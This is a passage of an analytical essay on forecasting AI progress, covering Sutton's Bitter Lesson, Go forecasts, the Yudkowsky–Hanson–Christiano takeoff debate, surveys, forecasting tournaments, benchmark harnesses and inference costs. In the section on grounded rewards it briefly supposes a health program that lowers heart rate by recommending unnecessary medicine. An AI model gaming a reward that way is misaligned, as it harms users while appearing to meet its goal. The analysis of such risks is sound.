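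Brundage similarly argued in 2016 that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player on the computers of 10 or 20 years earlier, and that on computers 10 or 20 years later they might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Tests of AlphaGo and Libratus measured how much each system lost without its search on particular hardware, but those results can't be combined into a general percentage for search's contribution across all of AI.

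### The "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had in the long run beaten methods that relied on people's knowledge of a subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

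Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge the quickest way to improve a program. It is also satisfying. But compute becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. By then, the hand-built knowledge has stopped producing gains and may make the program harder to scale. AlphaGo Zero fits this account well, since it dropped the human games and most of the hand-made Go features and became stronger. So do Libratus and Pluribus, which used no records of human play in training.

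The best objection came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still supplied knowledge, but in different ways. Convolutional networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also designed the networks and collected and labelled the training images. Brooks added that a fair comparison should count the cost of this work and of the computing power.

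Much of the later evidence supports him. OpenAI Five's developers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to write the rewards it learned from, such as points for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues report that these rewards were important for successful training. In Wu's tests, changes specific to Go reduced KataGo's training compute by a factor of about 2.5. In Patel and Han's experiment, people's work on choosing and filtering text saved more compute than all the changes to the model.

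Sutton could reply that most of these help a program to learn rather than tell it what to think. He recommended building in only methods that can discover knowledge for themselves, and a Transformer has less built-in knowledge of language than older programs with hand-written grammar rules. This is a fair defence of the lesson as advice about which kinds of method to work on, but the lesson is less useful for deciding between two general methods. An LSTM is also a general learning method that improves with compute, and in small experiments it was not far behind the Transformer. Sutton's argument gives no way to tell that the LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute as the Transformer at around 10^22 FLOP.

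## How well these advances were predicted

Go is the best-documented test of AI forecasting in this period because people had used several methods to predict when a program would beat the best players.

### Forecasts of Go

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years for a computer to beat a top human player at Go. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave a maximum of five years when Brundage asked him in 2015. At about the same time, game AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go.

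In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the past improvement of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass the best humans in four years. His prediction was about a year too early.

Yamashita came closest, but he was partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that repeating the calculation a year before AlphaGo's win would probably have given a later date. Then several groups added deep networks to their programs and progress sped up again. The trend line gave nearly the right date but didn't show how programs would improve. Coulom knew the existing methods as well as anyone, but a new combination of methods led to a win sooner than he had estimated. Bowling's prediction of at most five years was right, although it would also have been right if the win had come in 2019.

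After the Fan Hui match, DeepMind staff and others said that experts had expected such a result to take another decade. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey that supported this. When only a few opinions have been published, a writer can make the same result look surprising or expected by choosing which ones to cite.

Brundage made his own forecast the day before the Lee match. He extended the trend in DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo, which used different numbers of GPUs and two seconds per move, to the equivalent of five minutes per move. That is 150 times as much computation, or about 7.2 doublings. AlphaGo gained 54 Elo points per doubling between 8 and 280 GPUs, and at that rate the largest version would rise from 3,168 to about 3,560. Brundage's graph gave roughly 3,500, which was about Lee's level.

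This projection alone implied an even match. Brundage gave AlphaGo a "very good chance" of winning because DeepMind was also improving the program and Demis Hassabis, the company's head, seemed confident. AlphaGo won 4–1, but its new networks had made it far stronger than the version Brundage started from, so the match didn't test his projection. Jones's formula for Hex is easier to test because it assumes a fixed method.

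### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage then published a set of forecasts for 2017 with probabilities attached. In Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, he graded them with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. An 80% forecast that comes true adds only 0.04 to the sum, while a 70% forecast that fails adds 0.49.

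Brundage reported a score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. His calculation includes a conditional forecast that he said he was leaving out. Without it, he got seven of eleven right and his score is 0.21. He made three of the eleven forecasts by extending the trend in scores on Atari games. All three came true, with an average score of 0.12. The other eight averaged 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. This is a small sample, and two of the Atari forecasts concerned the same number, but Brundage also concluded that his simple extrapolations had done best.

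Brundage's successful Atari forecast depended on increased computing power. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score across the Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used much more computing power than earlier systems. Rainbow, the best system with resources similar to those of 2016, reached only 223%, so the forecast would have been wrong for a fixed amount of computing power.

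All four failures were too optimistic about progress:

- **Montezuma's Revenge:** He gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably beat humans at this Atari game, in which rewards are rare.
- **Transfer learning:** He gave a 70% chance of an impressive advance in applying what a system learned on one task to another.
- **Speech recognition:** He gave a 60% chance that it would be essentially solved.
- **StarCraft:** He gave a 60% chance that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of an annual competition. The best one came fourth.

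Brundage thought he had trusted a few optimistic experts too much on speech and Montezuma's Revenge, and had been swayed by how fashionable transfer learning was. But several of his forecasts had no upper limit, so he could not have underestimated progress on those.

### Whether the advances were jumps

Some people surprised by AlphaGo took it as evidence that AI progress comes in jumps. To test such claims, the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early a result arrives:

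jump = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applied this method to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained a jump of at least ten years. Ten events caused jumps of more than a century that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

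Neither of the AI cases in the study had a jump of ten years. The largest notable jump in chess was four years, in 2008, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. In image recognition, the winning ImageNet error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it by another 10.5 points the next year. At the earlier pace, that reduction would have taken 4.4 years instead of one, so it was a jump of 3.4 years. But the 2010 and 2011 results alone are very little evidence of the normal pace.

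Go was not among the 21 areas, although AI Impacts had named it in a project list, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. In chess, they took about 50 years. These long periods don't rule out a jump near the end.

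The size of any jump in Go depends heavily on the hardware adjustment. If Go programs had been gaining 100 Elo points a year, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone would have been worth about 2.5 years of progress with one GPU and nearly 10 with eight. The usual strength charts don't adjust for hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data include an event played on two-core laptops in 2014 and AlphaGo's match on 1,202 CPUs a year later. AlphaGo probably brought several years of progress at once, but the evidence doesn't support a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons brought.

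In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts also considered whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but said it had not investigated this claim. It doubted that a single case would mean much, and questioned whether researchers had tried to improve that ability before. It would expect more jumps if there were a clear jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

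### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Part of the dispute about jumps is whether one AI system could suddenly overtake everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008, calling such a rapid rise "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge and specialised parts from many companies would keep any one system from improving too quickly. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, and a single laboratory built it with a simple design. In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, though no program had redesigned itself.

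Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computers already had others, such as methods for sorting lists, that far surpass people at particular tasks. He expected an AI able to do most of the work in the economy to need complex combinations of many tools, so he thought finding one more was little evidence either way. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had argued that large steps in innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

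Later results support parts of both positions. AlphaZero and MuZero extended the same simple design to other games, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But DeepMind's lead in Go did not last. By 2019, KataGo had matched a reimplementation of AlphaZero with about 50 times less compute. AlphaGo Master had also made most of the gain over earlier versions while still learning from human games. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He said reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

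The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. He still expects this gradual progress to be very fast, with the world economy doubling in four years before it first doubles in one.

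The opposing argument is that a small change in technology can cause a large change in performance. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Yudkowsky's side, quotes the claim that AlphaGo added very little to existing technology yet broke the trend in Go. This is a good objection to assuming that slightly worse technology always gives slightly worse results. But computer Go was a small field before AlphaGo, and one or two people could build a leading program, so a large team could speed up progress a lot. Christiano's argument applies better to fields where many well-funded groups already compete.

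Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021 but found few short-term forecasts on which they disagreed enough to bet. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Reasoning models reached that level in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought it unlikely.

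### The expected route to Go

A forecaster can correctly predict when a milestone will be reached and still misjudge what it will mean. Russell and his colleagues had expected a successful Go program to split the board into loosely connected regions. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he pointed out that everyday life has the same structure. Someone writing a paper doesn't need to decide while writing whether to buy the milk or the butter first, but does need to finish before the shops close. A program that could divide a Go board this way might have helped with planning in the real world.

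AlphaGo won without any explicit method for dividing problems into parts. Its networks may have learned to treat parts of the board separately, but nobody had to discover a general way to do this. Winning at Go was a good test of that general ability only if programs couldn't win without it.

Suppose that an observer gives a 20% chance that AI researchers have found a general way to divide problems. The observer thinks that a program would have an 80% chance of winning with this method and only a 5% chance without it. When a program wins, the probability that researchers have found the method rises to

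0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 80%

But if programs actually had a 60% chance of winning without it, the correct probability is only

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 25%

The observer could have predicted the date of the win correctly and still made this mistake. To avoid it, a forecaster has to consider every way a program could pass the test, including ways that don't require the ability the test is supposed to measure. Chess had the same problem, because some people had long regarded skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

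It helps to decide in advance what a result would mean. Before the Lee match, Brundage wrote that he would think more highly of the generality of AlphaGo's methods if self-play alone was enough or if similar networks beat humans at other games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later met both conditions. Brundage also thought AlphaGo was progress towards general methods for building narrow systems, but not towards methods for building general systems.

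Interpretations made during the match were less reliable. After the second game, Yudkowsky suggested that a game against a superhuman machine might look evenly matched to human experts until the machine won. He said in a note in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this suggestion.

### Surveys of AI researchers

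For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. The years below are the survey date plus the median answer for each milestone.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, but not in that event |
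| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots were still well short of this in 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar beat 99.8% of ranked players in 2019, but was not clearly better than the best |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Language models could do this by 2022 |
| Write a history essay that gets a high grade at school | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
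| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Reasoning models reached gold-medal level in the olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2025 |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about writing and programming. They were probably wrong by decades about competition mathematics, although the olympiad and the Putnam are different contests. These errors probably arose because the methods that later worked for text and mathematics hardly existed in 2016, while robots still lacked data in the years that followed.

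The wording of the milestones also matters. The survey, taken just after Lee's defeat, asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played, perhaps 50,000 for Lee. The median forecast was about 2034, which would look absurd without that limit on training games. AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million in its first run.

Small changes in wording had an even larger effect on long-range forecasts. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation, the figure was 122 years. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong. In later surveys, the date for the first question became earlier, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone.

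### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments use more precise questions and score the forecasts. In 2019 the funding organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The combined forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

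About 70% of the forecasts were better than one that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Such a forecast would score zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead. But some questions were poor measures of AI progress. For example, some compute questions were about a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI.

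The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked more directly about spending on training. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. By 2023, Epoch AI had estimated that a completed run cost more than that.

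They were also too pessimistic about how much computing a dollar would buy. Some participants used outdated figures and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. To forecast spending, many took the current level and added a modest increase. Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had modelled the causes of AI progress, expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Her estimate of computing per dollar was more accurate than the superforecasters', partly because she used the discounted prices that large companies pay.

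The participants underestimated results as well as spending. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

Short-term scoring may even encourage such underestimates. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* points out that predicting no change works well until a rare event happens. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year and happens once in 50 years. Someone who always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0 for 49 years and averages 0.0200 overall. Someone who correctly says 2% averages 0.0196. With so small a difference, the scores would hardly show who understood the risk.

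### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts about products, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million self-driving taxis on the road within about a year. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. Waymo's driverless service, which opened to the public in 2020, had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025.

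Musk and Ford had a commercial interest in predicting early dates, but they also had working prototypes. In the 2018 interview, Russell said that self-driving cars still looked much like the 1987 prototype, although perception had improved a great deal since then. He worried that a very visible failure might bring wider disappointment with AI.

A benchmark usually measures average success, so a program can improve its score while making many mistakes. A driverless car has to be safe in nearly every situation, including rare ones. Going from 90% to 99% looks like most of the remaining progress on a benchmark, but it cuts the failure rate only tenfold. If a service can fail only once in a million attempts, it still has to become 10,000 times more reliable. Forecasters who extend the benchmark curve will therefore expect a usable product much too soon, even if they predict the score correctly.

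## What the combination allows one to predict

Deep learning and search have improved most steadily where a computer can check results quickly and accurately, where trying again is easy and safe, and where developers can keep adding computing power. Go and formal proofs have all three features, but driving on real roads lacks the second because a failed attempt may kill someone. In any field with all three, more training and more search should keep producing gains, provided the model already succeeds occasionally and so has something to learn from.

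### Why the cost of checking matters

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the check never makes a mistake. The average cost of one confirmed success is then

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

When attempts are expensive to check, choosing which ones to check matters more than making many of them. If an attempt costs $1 of computing and succeeds 1% of the time, a proof that a computer can check almost for free costs about $100. If the attempt is a design for a new material that a laboratory must spend $1,000 to make and test, a success costs about $100,000. Making computing ten times cheaper reduces the cost of the proof to about $10 but hardly changes the cost of the material. A network that judged designs well enough to raise the success rate to 10% would cut the cost of the material to about $10,000.

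Mathematics fits the forecast best, at least for problems that people can state in Lean. Programming fits nearly as well when there are good tests or a measurable goal, such as speed. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, so the forecast is weaker for qualities such as ease of maintenance, and for whether the customer needed the program.

In laboratory science, a simulator can check some properties quickly, but someone eventually has to do the experiment. With a 1% success rate, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Those attempts would take just over an hour at a minute each, but 14 weeks if each is a two-week experiment and the laboratory can run ten at a time. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of drugs, which need real-world trials, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake"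 on AI self-improvement.

Management suits the combination worst. Suppose a new way of running a company raises its yearly profit by 2%, while other causes typically move profit by 10% in either direction. Distinguishing the effect from chance would take a year of results from roughly 100 companies. AlphaGo Zero got the results of millions of games in three days. A program could practise on a simulated company, but the simulation would have to predict how employees, customers and competitors react.

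AI could still become good at management. Language models learned to write good essays mainly by imitating people, even though no program can mark an essay reliably, and they could learn much of a manager's work the same way. But there is less reason to expect steady gains beyond the level of the people they imitate.

The forecast would be wrong if developers greatly increased the compute for an easily checked field and the models stopped improving well short of the best possible results. This can happen on a small scale, since networks eventually got worse at draughts and Oware as they grew larger. If AI became better at management as quickly as it did at proofs, without any better way to check decisions, ease of checking could not be the main reason for the gains.

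### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of problems that were unsolved when the benchmark was created. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time per problem.

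GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

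Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than the official budget of $300. Astra therefore solved 3% of the problems within that budget and 7% when Epoch AI spent more, though only the 3% counts as a benchmark score. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so each additional problem solved cost roughly $67,000. Most of that money went to 172 attempts on the other 63 problems, all of which failed. Larger budgets helped with a few problems that were already within Astra's reach.

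By 29 October 2026, AI systems and people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Anyone who had treated Astra's five as the year's limit would have been wrong within two months. But AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results, so a forecaster can't tell from the 17 solutions how much such a proof costs or how often an attempt fails.

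Requiring a Lean proof also lowers scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary-language proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the shorter version could cite. Epoch AI has another test of unsolved problems with quite different conditions. Models get four attempts of a million output tokens each and can search the web, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

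### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

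| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | With OpenAI's features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Better results did not cost more, either. The best run in the standard harness cost about half as much as the run without reasoning, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it.

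OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness for both, Astra's score was still 8 times Sol's, rather than 13 times.

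The results also contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI to solve a new game. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game, work that human programmers had done for Go. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added programs that handled combat and predicted the guards' patrols.

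ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Because the games meet the conditions for steady gains, Astra's success on them is little evidence about fields where those conditions are not met.

In programming, a clearer description of the task can replace some of the model's thinking. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested this on a few real software bugs. On one of them, the model succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort when it had only the original bug report. With ten more-structured descriptions of the same task, the rate was 99.6%. On most of the other bugs, the model nearly always succeeded whatever the description or effort, so knowing either would not have changed a forecast much.

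A forecast that Astra would solve half of ARC-AGI-3 could have been right or wrong on the same day, depending on the harness, the effort setting, the budget and the number of attempts. A testable forecast would have to specify all four.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton expect trial-and-error learning to spread far beyond games and proofs. They argue that imitating people probably cannot take AI past human level in many important fields, and that developers will soon have used up most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They conclude that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

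For tasks without a proof checker, Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion of an action. If a user asked a health assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture based on how satisfied the user said they were. Silver and Sutton think many such signals are available, including profits, exam results and energy consumption.

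Plentiful signals can still be poor checks. Resting heart rate changes slowly and for many reasons, and a program could lower it by recommending unnecessary medicine. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward over time, but this works only if people notice the problem before it does much harm. They also say that the earlier game programs never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems. They propose grounded rewards as a way to do this, but their 2025 essay offers no experiment outside mathematics and computing to show that such rewards suffice.

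*Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. He has also taken a more radical position. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for one of the company's investors, describes a planned "superlearner" that would learn without pretraining or imitation, as AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

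The difficulty is getting started. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random play because even random games produce a winner, but a program that typed at random would practically never write a correct proof or a working business plan. DeepSeek's R1-Zero avoided this problem by starting from a pretrained model. Silver's company therefore needs tasks that progress gradually from very easy to hard, and its investors do mention "a world built to teach it".

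Sutton seems to disagree with this part of the plan. He has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an AI system must keep learning while in use. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. If he is right about simulators, a program trained in an artificial world will keep meeting situations that its designers left out, as robots trained in simulation have.

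### Repeating the AlphaGo loop with language models

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, applies AlphaGo's training loop to general-purpose AI. A developer gives a model extra time, tools and parallel copies so it produces better work than usual. The developer then trains a new model to produce equally good work quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. In the scenario, this works first for mathematics and programming. By 2027 the models can also judge more subjective work well enough to learn from it in the same way, and progress speeds up sharply.

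The step to subjective work is the weakest part of this forecast. In Go, the rules settle who won, and the result of each game corrects the network's mistaken estimates. If a model marks its own business plans, its errors of judgement become part of the next model's training. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a press summary of a Google DeepMind analysis, likewise mentions that self-improvement can stall when evaluation is not reliable enough. Outside experts could test the scenario by rating the work from each round without knowing which model produced it. If the models' own ratings kept rising while the experts' did not, the loop would have failed.

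Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI at all. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as a model writes. If every token has an independent chance e of spoiling the answer for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.1%, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% over 10,000. But reasoning models can detect a mistake and go back, so most errors are not final. Astra's two official Erdős solutions took 15 and 16 hours of work, which would be almost impossible if no error could be corrected.

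LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger. He holds that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting, and he favours world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC. Robots' low success rates at unfamiliar sites support him. However, two general-purpose models did better at such sites than a specialised robot model, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Language models can evidently learn to predict some consequences of actions, but it is unclear whether they will learn to do so for slippery, flexible or half-hidden objects.

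### When a demonstrated ability becomes affordable

Toby Ord expects progress to slow because users have to pay for longer answers every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that new abilities often start out expensive but argues that they soon get cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

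Epoch AI also doubts that the returns from reinforcement learning are as poor as Ord estimates. In one smaller experiment, each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with the method DeepSeek used.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. It calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token, then tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. On science and mathematics tests, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and wrote longer answers.

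So Ord is right about the newest abilities, and Epoch AI is right about older ones. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond with higher spending per answer, which supports Ord. They found a much smaller share for competition mathematics and programming.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, and estimated that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheaper new models appeared, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data do not establish any decline in the price of completing a whole task.

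Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few buyers would choose on price, while Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the most for their price. Zhu's measure is better suited to a national price index. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is more relevant to predicting when an ability will become affordable, because that takes only one cheap model that has it. But a cheap model trained to imitate a larger one may match it on benchmarks and still be less reliable on other work.

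A forecast depends heavily on the choice of rate. Epoch AI gives the example of a complicated programming task that an AI system can first do for $50,000.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Time until the task costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token across the market | 1.7-fold | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA-Diamond scores | 1.7-fold | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main estimate | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
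| Emberson and Roodman, cost per task, cited by Zhu | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA-Diamond scores | 31-fold | 16 months |

Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, so a newly demonstrated ability may become affordable sooner than the average rate implies, but the fastest rates are the least likely to last. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cut the price from $50,000 to $500 in about four years, though the interval allows for anything from two and a half to eleven years.

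A shortage of chips could delay this further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarce computing power will raise the price of the most capable models, while most users turn to smaller ones that catch up quickly. A laboratory could then demonstrate an ability well before it had enough chips to offer that ability to many customers, even if the cost of each answer were falling.

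### Where the tests run out

All these forecasts need a measure that still works as models improve. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the test, the length at which it would succeed half the time is greater than that of any task in the test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

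If this length doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in just over five months, but METR could not confirm this with those tasks. Adding longer tasks would take a lot of labour. Having one person do each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 3,200 hours, nearly two years of full-time work, and would give only one human completion time per task.

Benchmarks with a maximum score have a similar limitation. Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that test can measure little further progress. Unsolved problems leave more room for improvement, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are. Everyone who had tried Erdős's problem 74 had failed, but Astra solved it in all six attempts, once for $47. Because no person had solved it, there was no human time to compare with Astra's.
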